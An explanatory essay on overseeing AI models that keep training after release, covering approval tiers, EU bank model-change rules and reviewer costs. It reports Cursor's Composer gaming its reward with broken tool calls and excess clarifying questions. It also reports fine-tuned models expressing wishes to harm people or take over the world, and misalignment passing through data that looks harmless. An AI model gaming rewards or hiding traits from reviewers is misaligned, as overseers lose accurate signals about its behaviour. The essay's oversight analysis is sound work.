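# Overseeing AI models that keep learning when people cannot approve every update

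## How a model changes: objectives, gradient steps and checkpoints

Some developers keep training their AI models after release, using data from the models' use, while people rely on them. A common safeguard for important software is to require a named person to approve each change before it takes effect. This works when someone has proposed the change and can describe it. It is hard to apply to a model that is still learning, because training changes the model automatically in tiny steps, often thousands in a single run, and nobody proposes or describes the individual steps. Anyone who has to govern such a model, or judge whether its developer governs it well, therefore needs to know what changes when it learns and at which points there is a decision for a person to make.

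### What one gradient step does

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between the units of a network. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that even a specialist would struggle to work out what a model was for from individual weights such as −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191.

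Training starts from an objective, meaning whatever it rewards or penalises. In the simplest case the objective is a loss function, a formula that turns each output into a number, higher for worse outputs. The training program runs the model on some examples, computes the loss, and works out for every weight how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves all the weights a short way downhill:

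*new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss*

Each move is called a gradient step. The developer controls its length by setting a small number, the learning rate.

A toy model with two weights shows the arithmetic. It scores each request by adding the first weight if the request mentions a weapon and the second weight if it uses technical language, and it refuses when the score exceeds 0.5. The weights start at 0.1 and 0.3. A technical request for help with building a weapon has both features, so it scores 0.4 and the model answers it. The developer wants this request to score 1 and uses the squared distance from that target as the loss, which is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises each weight by 0.12, to 0.22 and 0.42. The score is now 0.64, the loss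 has dropped to about 0.13, and the model refuses. After ten gradient steps, the weights are close to 0.4 and 0.6 and the score is 0.996.

Training a real model repeats this with up to billions of weights, averages the slopes over a batch of examples, and usually adjusts the size of the move separately for each weight. People still choose the target, the examples and the learning rate, but they don't choose the resulting numbers, such as the 0.12.

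### From gradient steps to a released model

Developers periodically save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, which they can test, release or return to later. They do not normally release the result of each gradient step. For example, in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) took 936 gradient steps to teach a small language model one task, and tested the result only afterwards. Users receive an update when a new checkpoint replaces the one previously released. Updates may be months apart or only a few hours apart. Cursor, which makes coding software, releases a new checkpoint of its Composer model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

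Much of this training starts with a model that already works. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal contracts. LoRA, a variant that needs less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that are added to them. This still changes how the model behaves, so for oversight a new set of extra weights counts as a weight change like any other.

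In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a reward function or a grader scores them, and gradient steps make high-scoring attempts more likely, all without example answers. The update rule has the same form as before, except that it adjusts the weights to increase expected reward instead of to reduce loss. Developers use a version with scores based on human preferences to train chatbots to behave acceptably, which includes refusing dangerous requests.

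### Testing one model and using its successors

For most language models, training stops before public release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, users interact with the same weights that evaluators tested, and the test report stays valid until the next update.

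In continuous learning, which researchers also call continual learning, a model's weights keep changing after release. The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Usually, users work with a frozen CodeBot for months while the developer collects feedback, trains a second version, tests it and ships it. Under continuous learning, CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Evaluators tested a model M, but users get M′, then M″ and later versions, and after six months the report on M describes a model that nobody is using.

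CodeBot might drift in several ways that nobody intended. It might get better at exploiting software vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. If it is rewarded for user satisfaction, it might gradually refuse less, because most users who object to a refusal turn out to have a good reason. It might even become more cautious when a conversation resembles a test. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the one about refusals depends on the objective, so a developer who rewarded something other than satisfaction would get a different drift. But M and M′ differ as soon as the weights change after the test, whatever the objective.

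Some features make an assistant seem to learn without changing its weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name has usually looked it up in a stored file, and one that cites this morning's news has retrieved a web page. In both cases the system adds text to the model's input. That text can change the answers, but an operator who finds something harmful in it can delete it. The Initiative points out that nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that training has put into the weights. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but this also discards whatever else the model has learned since.

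### Where continuous learning is in use

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning after deployment, and concede that most do not, a norm they call "train-then-fix". Their best examples of continued learning are narrow products. Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company takes one and a half to two hours to deploy a model and collect data for the next one. Cursor reports that the method led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to passengers with an algorithm that revises its estimates from the outcomes of its own matches. Lyft credits the algorithm with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves,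 and Behdin and colleagues cite them to support their case for continued learning.

Cursor trains on what users do, but it deploys a series of checkpoints that each stay fixed while in service. Lyft's system is closer to CodeBot because it adjusts while it works. This difference matters for oversight. Lyft's engineers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before releasing the system worldwide, they ran long switchback experiments, in which a market alternates between the old algorithm and the new one.

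Some companies now sell continual retraining as a service. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets customers connect an open model to their own work software and retrain it automatically on the feedback. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it for contract analysis and company valuation.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reported in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. That still appears to be true a year later, though it is hard to be sure because developers disclose little about how often they alter a model already in service. OpenAI still releases numbered versions, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Grok 4.20, from Elon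 Musk's company xAI, may be the closest to an exception. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says Musk confirmed weekly upgrades in March and asked users for feedback. It is unclear whether that feedback went into training, and each weekly upgrade is a new version rather than a model that changes as people talk to it.

Researchers are trying to close the gap. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) objects that a deployed model "gains nothing from these interactions" and proposes a loop in which each improved model is redeployed to gather better experience. *CLaaS* (2026) puts a similar loop behind an ordinary chat interface. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni at Google have described a "sleep" phase, a scheduled offline period in which a model moves what it picked up in use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t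 Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* stresses that people still define the training rules for the sleep phase. None of this is evidence that a product is on sale, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) says the field still lacks effective methods for learning directly from users.

### Why harmless training can undo safety training

One reason for the delay is catastrophic forgetting, in which the gradient steps that teach a network something new overwrite what it had learned before. In the toy model, training left weights of about 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary technical questions, which mention no weapon, therefore score 0.6, and the model wrongly refuses them. To correct this, the developer fine-tunes the model on such questions with a target score of 0. Only the second weight affects their score, so only that weight changes. Ten gradient steps reduce it to about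 0.06, and the model now answers the harmless questions. But the score for the request for help with a weapon has also fallen, to 0.46, so the model answers that request too.

The second round of training included no harmful examples, and the loss was still the squared distance from a target. The model could have learned both lessons with weights of 1 and 0, but the gradient steps did not reach those weights because the loss in that round covered only the harmless questions.

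*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) explains the loss of safe behaviour in real language models in the same way, treating safety training as an earlier task that later fine-tuning overwrites. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how much safe behaviour is lost as fine-tuning continues. They taught two open models three harmless tasks in a row (writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions) in all six possible orders, and tested the models on 240 harmful requests along the way. Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of the requests at the start and with 33.5% on average at the end. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. Compliance rose in both models under all six orders, but the order made a large difference, with Llama's final rate ranging from 19.6% to 52.1%.

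These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the training included no reminders of safe behaviour, which a careful developer would add. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested training with reminders, mixing 500 stored examples with suitable refusals and answers into the 5,000 new ones for each task. Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.0%, but it refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 13.0% before any fine-tuning. A gentler method, which penalises the model for departing from its original outputs on the stored examples, raised that figure only to 18.1%, but it left compliance with harmful requests at 46.7%, not far below where it started. Forgetting therefore looks preventable, at least in models of this size. But the strongest remedy made the model refuse many more harmless requests, and a developer who checked only the scores on the three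 tasks, which hardly moved, would have missed this.

Weights can also change without any gradient steps. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and a workspace with gradients turned off. The model edited itself by writing and testing short programs, and its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. The result comes from a preprint about one family of models, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, found no independent replication. The article also quotes the researchers as wanting every new version a model makes of itself to be "confirmed by a person before it is used".

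In that experiment, a person could have approved every edit, since the first eight sessions with a built-in check produced three. In the forgetting experiment, training on a single sequence of three tasks took 2,808 gradient steps and produced three checkpoints, using a loss function that two researchers had chosen beforehand. Should a person approve each gradient step, each checkpoint or the loss function?

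## Telling an objective change from a routine update

The loss function is the easiest of these to put before a person, because someone wrote it and can explain what it is for. The practical task is therefore to separate the changes that somebody decided to make from those that training produces by itself. Three questions, asked in order, do most of the sorting:

1. Did anyone alter the reward, the graders, the written rules behind them, or the source of feedback? If so, this is an objective change and needs sign-off, meaning approval by a named person before it takes effect.
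2. Did the permitted data or the permitted uses change? If so, the objective may be the same as before, but the earlier tests may not cover the new situation, so a person should approve this too.
3. Did the same process simply run again? If so, the result is a routine update. If not, somebody has changed something else about the training, such as the learning rate or the model it starts from, and should have to say what.

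The source of feedback counts as part of the objective because changing it can change what the model is rewarded for, even if every existing formula stays the same. OpenAI made such a change in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

The order of the questions matters because a single release often contains several changes. A checkpoint trained on a new reward also comes from another run of the usual training program, so an engineer who asked the last question first could easily mistake it for a routine update.

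### Cursor's Composer as a worked example

Cursor's coding model Composer is a good test case because Jackson and colleagues describe both its ordinary training cycle and two occasions when the company changed the reward.

Each cycle starts from the checkpoint in use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from users' interactions with it and converts their reactions into reward signals. The training program adjusts all the weights to fit these signals. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours. It is kept short so that the model in training stays almost identical to the model that produced the data. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where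 it still helps.

A new checkpoint is a routine update if the reward, the kinds of data and the uses are the same as in the previous cycle, no matter how much the weights have changed.

Cursor measured the benefit by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5 (an A/B test). Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without error margins. They also don't show whether the reward is a good one, since Composer twice learned to score well in ways Cursor had not intended (reward hacking).

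One case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a task with probability *p*, then a genuine attempt scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, while a discarded example scores 0. A broken call therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below one half, and Composer did learn to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, it can never score higher than a genuine attempt does on average.

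In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, so without intervention the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and modified the reward function.

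This habit could even have improved one of the measures in the A/B test, the share of edits that persist. Suppose one request in five is risky, and users keep 90% of Composer's edits on easy requests and 40% on risky ones. They keep 80% of its edits overall. If Composer instead answers every risky request with a question, they keep 90% of its edits, but it makes fewer of them. A reviewer who sees this share rise should therefore also ask for the number of edits.

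Both habits developed through routine updates, because nobody had altered anything, but both repairs were objective changes. Training had ignored broken calls before the repair to them and penalised them afterwards. It would be easy to misclassify that repair as routine, since an engineer could describe it as a fix to a data filter that only changed which examples the program kept. A change counts as an objective change if it affects what training rewards or penalises, whichever part of the software the engineer edited.

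Jackson and colleagues also mention two plans that would need approval, though they look minor from an engineering point of view. The first is to have Composer take on longer tasks. Users now react within an hour of a suggested edit, but on longer tasks they will react less often and judge a complete outcome, which changes the feedback used in training. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would change the permitted data and uses.

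The company is not very worried about reward hacking in this kind of training. It argues that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done will object, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which get in the user's way, but less convincing for habits that users enjoy, such as flattery, which would raise the reward without drawing complaints.

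### Recording what changed and how long it lasts

People may not be able to tell from a log of weight changes which ones followed an objective change. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, classify 48 ways of adapting a trained model by mechanism, goal, data, persistence, scope and type of model. They call altering an objective "a highly consequential regulatory event", but deliberately leave it out of the mechanism category because the mechanism, gradient steps that alter weights, is the same with any reward. A routine Composer checkpoint and the one trained after the repair to broken calls would both be logged as a "parametric update".

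Afdideh and colleagues would record the new objective under goal and data, and document the training protocol separately. In the Composer case, though, the goal was still better coding help and the data still came from user interactions, so only the protocol documentation would have shown the repair to the reward. The reward therefore needs its own version number.

The taxonomy is more helpful on persistence, meaning how long a change lasts:

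| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled permanent | Weights change on a fixed timetable | Monthly retraining |
| Ad hoc permanent | Weights change in response to an event | An emergency patch |
| Bounded cumulative | Changes build up over a list of tasks fixed in advance | Learning five named tasks in turn |
| Unbounded cumulative | Changes build up with no planned end | Learning from a stream of new data |
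| Version-persistent | Weights stay the same, but another lasting part of the system changes | A new system prompt |
| Session-ephemeral | Added text affects one request or session | A user's prompt |
| Transient | Weights or internal signals change briefly and then revert | Adapting to one test input, then restoring the weights |
| Pipeline-dependent | A change in data preparation lasts as long as the training that uses it | Selecting different examples to label |

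Composer fits two of these. Each of its checkpoints, which come every five hours, looks like a scheduled permanent change, which Afdideh and colleagues say a developer can specify in advance. The series as a whole seems to be an unbounded cumulative change, because it has no planned end and each checkpoint builds on the last. They suggest extra monitoring for changes of this kind because no advance plan can set out all the limits. A year of checkpoints may therefore not be routine, even if each one is.

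None of these categories decides whether a change is a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act, which has legal tests of its own.

### Cases where nobody changed the objective

The distinction is under most strain when the reward formula stays fixed and its effect changes anyway. Suppose a coding model earns 1 when a user keeps an edit and 0 otherwise. Professional programmers keep 70% of short edits and 40% of long ones. Beginners keep 50% of short edits and 80% of long ones. If 80% of users are professionals, the average reward is

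*short edit: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66*

*long edit: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48*

and training favours short edits. If the share of professionals drops to 30%, a short edit earns 0.56 and a long one 0.68, so the same formula now favours long edits. The switch comes when professionals make up exactly half of the users.

The classification depends on why the users changed. If the company launched an edition for beginners, it changed the permitted uses, and someone should have approved the change. If beginners started using the model on their own, nobody made a decision, and every checkpoint counts as a routine update under the three questions. That label accurately describes what the developer did but is a poor guide to what the model is learning. Afdideh and colleagues list changing patterns of use, which they call prompt drift, among the reasons deployed models get worse.

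A sensible remedy is to have whoever approves the reward also approve a description of the expected users. In the example, the description might be that at least 60% are professionals. If the share falls below that, the developer treats it as a change in the source of feedback and asks for sign-off again. This only works for characteristics the developer can measure, and users' tastes can change while their job titles stay the same.

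A model can also acquire a goal that its objective did not specify. In a simple case, the toy model with two weights learned to refuse harmless technical questions along with the request about a weapon. Larger models can likewise learn an aim that earns a high reward during training but produces unintended behaviour in new situations, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation. Nobody proposes the change for approval, and every checkpoint passes as routine, so the developer has to find the problem by testing behaviour. Composer's habit of asking questions showed up in a figure that Cursor was already tracking, but another habit might not. Once the developer finds such a goal, someone has to decide whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the objective or accept the behaviour.

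A routine update can do more harm than an objective change, so the level of approval an update needs does not indicate how dangerous it is. Routine updates need less individual approval only because there is so little a person could usefully decide about them beforehand.

Changes to prompts and memory can alter behaviour without any gradient step. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation, and editing one sentence of it can affect all users at once. Afdideh and colleagues treat such an edit as a change to the system, although the weights stay the same. It is an objective change only if the text also guides the grader. Some developers use the same written rules to instruct a model and to score its answers, so editing those rules changes both the model's instructions and its objective.

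In continuous learning, a new prompt also affects the weights indirectly, because it changes the model's answers and users' reactions to those answers help train the next checkpoint. Restoring the old prompt on the same day undoes the edit completely, but restoring it after a few training cycles does not. Changes to a shared system prompt therefore deserve sign-off and a test before release, even though the edit itself involves no retraining.

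A note that the system stores about one user needs no more approval than that user's own prompt. Changing the rules for what the system may store, or deciding to train on stored notes, needs more approval because either one changes the permitted data.

### How EU bank supervisors sort model changes

Bank supervisors have used a tiered scheme of this kind for more than a decade. Banks in the EU must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted exposures, which are roughly their loans, each multiplied by a figure for its risk. With permission, a bank may estimate the risk with its own models. A model that finds less risk lets the bank hold less capital, so supervisors want to know when the model changes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets three levels of control:

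- **Prior permission** for changes on a list of material ones, and for any change that lowers the whole banking group's risk-weighted exposures for credit by 1.5%, or those covered by the model in question by 15% or more.
- **Prior notice**, at least two months ahead, for a list of lesser changes and for any change that lowers the exposures covered by the model by at least 5%.
- **Later notice**, at least once a year, for everything else.

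The percentages measure only decreases, because those are the changes that can save a bank capital. If in doubt, the bank must choose the stricter level.

A bank could get around thresholds like these by cutting a large change into pieces. Suppose it needs permission for a revision that would lower the exposures covered by one model by 18%. It could instead make four revisions of 4.8% each. Each is below 5%, but together they lower the exposures by almost 18% (0.952⁴ ≈ 0.82). Unless one of them was on a list or the model covered a very large part of the bank's lending, the bank could report them all afterwards. The regulation therefore forbids splitting one material change into several smaller ones.

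The ban works if somebody planned a large change and divided it up. It is harder to apply to a learning model, where fifty small updates can add up to a large change that nobody planned. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, has proposed a revision that comes closer to covering this case. The *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) keeps the same percentages for model changes but asks banks to assess modifications "of the same nature" as a single change. As an exception, if a change is phased in over more than a year, a bank may assess it in parts, provided this makes the work more efficient and the bank notifies the supervisor of its plan. The draft needs the Commission's endorsement, which it does not appear to have received yet.

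The draft also tries to define what counts as a change to a model. The 2014 regulation exempted the "on-going alignment" of models to the data used for calculation, and banks and supervisors disagreed about what this covered. Under the draft, recalibrating a model changes it, even if the only reason is new data, but running the same model on the bank's current loans does not. The equivalent distinction for a language model is between taking gradient steps on new conversations and answering new questions with frozen weights. So a routine update is still a change, and the developer has to account for it.

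At the same time, the draft would automatically require permission for fewer changes. These include replacing a simple linear model with a neural network and fundamentally changing the definition of default, which determines what the model is trying to predict and is the nearest thing in banking to an objective. Improving the data and then recalibrating would need only prior notice, unless the effect crossed one of the percentages for permission. The scheme sorts changes by kind first, then checks the size of the effect for those that look harmless.

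This was done because too many changes had needed approval. According to the EBA (2026), the number of applications had caused long waits and delayed banks in correcting deficiencies in their models. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, made 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, and requests from banks triggered more than 90% of them. The ECB (2026) announced in March that from 1 October it would let banks use most material changes soon after applying, if their own control staff vouched for the revised model. Until an on-site investigation, risk weights may not fall below 98% of their current level, so a bank whose new model would cut them by 18% gets a cut of only 2% at first. An AI developer could do something similar by giving a new checkpoint to a small share of users until someone has reviewed it.

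The percentages themselves would be difficult to copy. Risk-weighted exposure is a single number that matters directly to the supervisor, and language models have no equivalent. In the forgetting experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, scores on the trained tasks hardly changed while the models became much more willing to help with harmful requests. An AI developer would need to set separate limits for several behaviours before knowing which one would change.

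Another part of the draft is easier to apply to AI models. It requires a bank to tell the supervisor before it clearly loosens the tests it uses to check its models, but lets the bank report a tightening afterwards. Cursor uses release tests to choose which checkpoints reach users, so lowering the pass mark could let a worse model through without any change to the reward or the data. Asking the three questions only about training would miss this.

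### What level of approval each change needs

With release tests added, the three questions and the banking tiers suggest this scheme for a model that keeps learning:

| Change | Level of approval | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New reward, grader, written rule for grading or source of feedback | Sign-off before training | Someone can describe and justify it, and it affects every later checkpoint |
| New kind of data, user group or use | Sign-off before it takes effect | Earlier tests may not cover it |
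| Looser release test | Sign-off; later notice is enough for a stricter one | It lets through checkpoints that would have failed |
| New base model or type of model | Sign-off | Results from the old model may not carry over |
| New learning rate or other training setting | Prior notice, or sign-off outside an agreed range | It can change how far and how fast behaviour moves |
| New shared system prompt or document store | Sign-off and a test before release | It reaches all users at once and may influence later training |
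| New checkpoint from the same process | Automatic tests before release and periodic review of the series | There is no new decision about the objective, but small changes can add up |
| Shift in users under a fixed reward | Monitoring, then sign-off if it passes an agreed limit | Nobody proposed it, yet it can reverse what training favours |
| Goal that the objective did not specify | No prior approval is possible; sign-off for the response | Only tests of behaviour can reveal it |
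| One user's prompt or stored note | None, within approved rules for storage | It normally affects only that user |
| Single gradient step | None | Nobody proposes it or can describe its effect |

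## What approving every update would cost and what it would show

Under this scheme, nearly all changes to a model's weights take effect without a person approving each one. Someone who distrusts the developer may find that too lenient and want a person to approve every update, or even every gradient step. Such a rule would have advantages, so it is worth working out what it would require and what the reviewers would learn.

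### The case for sign-off

Sign-off makes a named person accountable for a change. That person has a reason to look for problems, and if something goes wrong, an investigator knows whom to ask. Sign-off also lets someone reject a change before it reaches users, which matters because a harmful pattern is hard to remove from the weights later.

A more ambitious reason is to stop AI systems from directing their own development. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed on a list of red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that AI systems must not "copy or improve"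 themselves without people's explicit approval and help.

It is unclear whether continuous learning crosses this line. The signatories say it covers exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", but they don't define improvement. If any gain counts, a person must approve every gradient step that lowers the loss, whereas if only a new system counts, the rule applies to each checkpoint. The rule may be narrower still, because it refers to a system improving "itself". Composer does not do this in the ordinary sense, because Cursor's staff chose the reward and built the program that does the training. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports the narrow reading, since it describes a ban on systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators".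 The model that rewrote its own weights in the experiment by Fan and colleagues comes much closer to the line, although researchers had given it access and set up the task.

The signatories also leave open whether one approval can cover a whole process. If it can, a person who approves Composer's reward and training program has also approved the checkpoints that follow. Otherwise, someone has to approve each checkpoint.

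### Three calculations

How much work approval takes depends mostly on what the person has to approve. The three cases below use invented but plausible inputs, except for the five-hour interval in the second, which is Composer's fastest pace. A full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

**Every gradient step.** Suppose a training run has 10,000 gradient steps of one minute each, and training stops after each step for a ten-minute review, day and night.

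*training alone: 10,000 × 1 minute ≈ 7 days*

*training with review: 10,000 × 11 minutes ≈ 76 days*

The reviews take 1,667 hours, and the computers stand idle for all of that time. If the computers cost $2,000 an hour to rent, the idle time adds $3.3 million to the cost of the run. Salaries add far less, because the reviews take less than one person's working year. The delay also defeats the purpose of a short cycle like Cursor's, because the data would be more than two months old by the end.

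We assume that one shared model produces a new checkpoint every five hours, or 1,752 a year, and that reviewing each one takes 40 person-hours.

*1,752 × 40 hours ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 39 reviewers*

At $250,000 a year each, the reviewers would cost just under $10 million a year, which a large firm could afford. With eight on duty around the clock, each review would take five hours, so users would receive every checkpoint one cycle late.

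Suppose a million users each have their own copy of a model, every copy updates daily, and reviewing each update takes one minute.

*1,000,000 × 1 minute ÷ 480 minutes in a shift ≈ 2,100 reviewers*

That many people would have to be on duty every day of the year, so the developer would need to employ about 3,400. Each copy would need six hours of review a year, which at $50 an hour would cost about $300, more than the $240 a year from a $20 monthly subscription. One minute would leave reviewers almost no time to read after opening the file, and they would also be looking through strangers' private conversations.

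Cost therefore rules out sign-off for gradient steps and personal copies, but not for the checkpoints of a shared model. Sweeping claims about human review tend to miss this distinction. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI works on AI governance, calls it "a comforting fiction" that people can supervise AI one decision at a time. He may be right about systems that make millions of decisions a second, but developers choose how often to release a checkpoint and can slow down to have each one reviewed. This still leaves open what the 39 reviewers would look at.

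### Narrow training with broad effects

A reviewer who compares two checkpoints directly sees billions of slightly changed numbers and can't tell from them whether the model has become more willing to help with a weapon. Two lines of research show that reading the training data instead can be misleading.

The first began with *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model learned to write insecure code, as anyone who had read the data would expect. But it also gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20%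 of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected as interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues also ran. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. The effect therefore depended on why the model appeared to be writing the flawed code. A reviewer who only checked the code for vulnerabilities would have treated the harmful and harmless sets of insecure code alike.

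The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after training on wrong answers about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a human reviewer is more likely to miss the subtle ones.

Later work found the effect in only some models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a plan to track the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models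 became misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one seed.

The misalignment also came late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by the eighth of about 40 gradient steps and was still no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This helps with prevention but weakens the case for reading the data, because the safe and misaligned checkpoints came from the same dataset and loss function and differed only in how long the model had trained.

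Other details that a reviewer might dismiss also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the prompts while keeping their content reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models fine-tuned on a mixture that included ordinary chat data became noticeably misaligned. Routine updates usually contain plenty of ordinary data, so they are probably less at risk than these experiments suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result that is more worrying for a model like Composer. Training a model to hack its reward had the same kind of effect, even though the data contained nothing harmful.

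Researchers still can't predict which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size. It also warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours. Reviewers therefore need results from the new checkpoint itself, broken down by kind of behaviour.

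### Harmless data that carry a trait

A careful reader could find something wrong with the insecure code, but not with the training data in the second line of research. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any reference to owls from the output and used it to fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment spread from teacher to student in the same way, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations.

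A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose the student's weights are 1 and 1, and the teacher, which started as the same model, now has 1.2 and 0.9. The number task uses the sum of the two weights, so the student outputs 2 and the teacher 2.1. One gradient step on the squared difference, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises both of the student's weights to 1.02. If a question about owls uses only the first weight, the student's answer moves from 1 to 1.02, closer to the teacher's 1.2, although the training included no such question. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that a small enough gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights overall towards the teacher's. But the second weight in this example moved away from the teacher's 0.9, so not every trait has to carry over.

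Replications have also had mixed results. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and found that it extends to preferences for politicians. A student model trained on ordinary number sequences named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while one trained on sequences from a teacher that favoured him named him in about 78%. But another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that favoured them.

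To check whether the data revealed the trait, Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. Given one of each, it would pick out the teacher's sequence 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person reading the numbers could not tell the sequences apart.

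Ordinary prose does not necessarily reveal more either. Gisler and colleagues had a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase unrelated sentences, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model rated as faithful. Student models trained on these paraphrases preferred dolphins by 19 percentage points more than students trained on neutral paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

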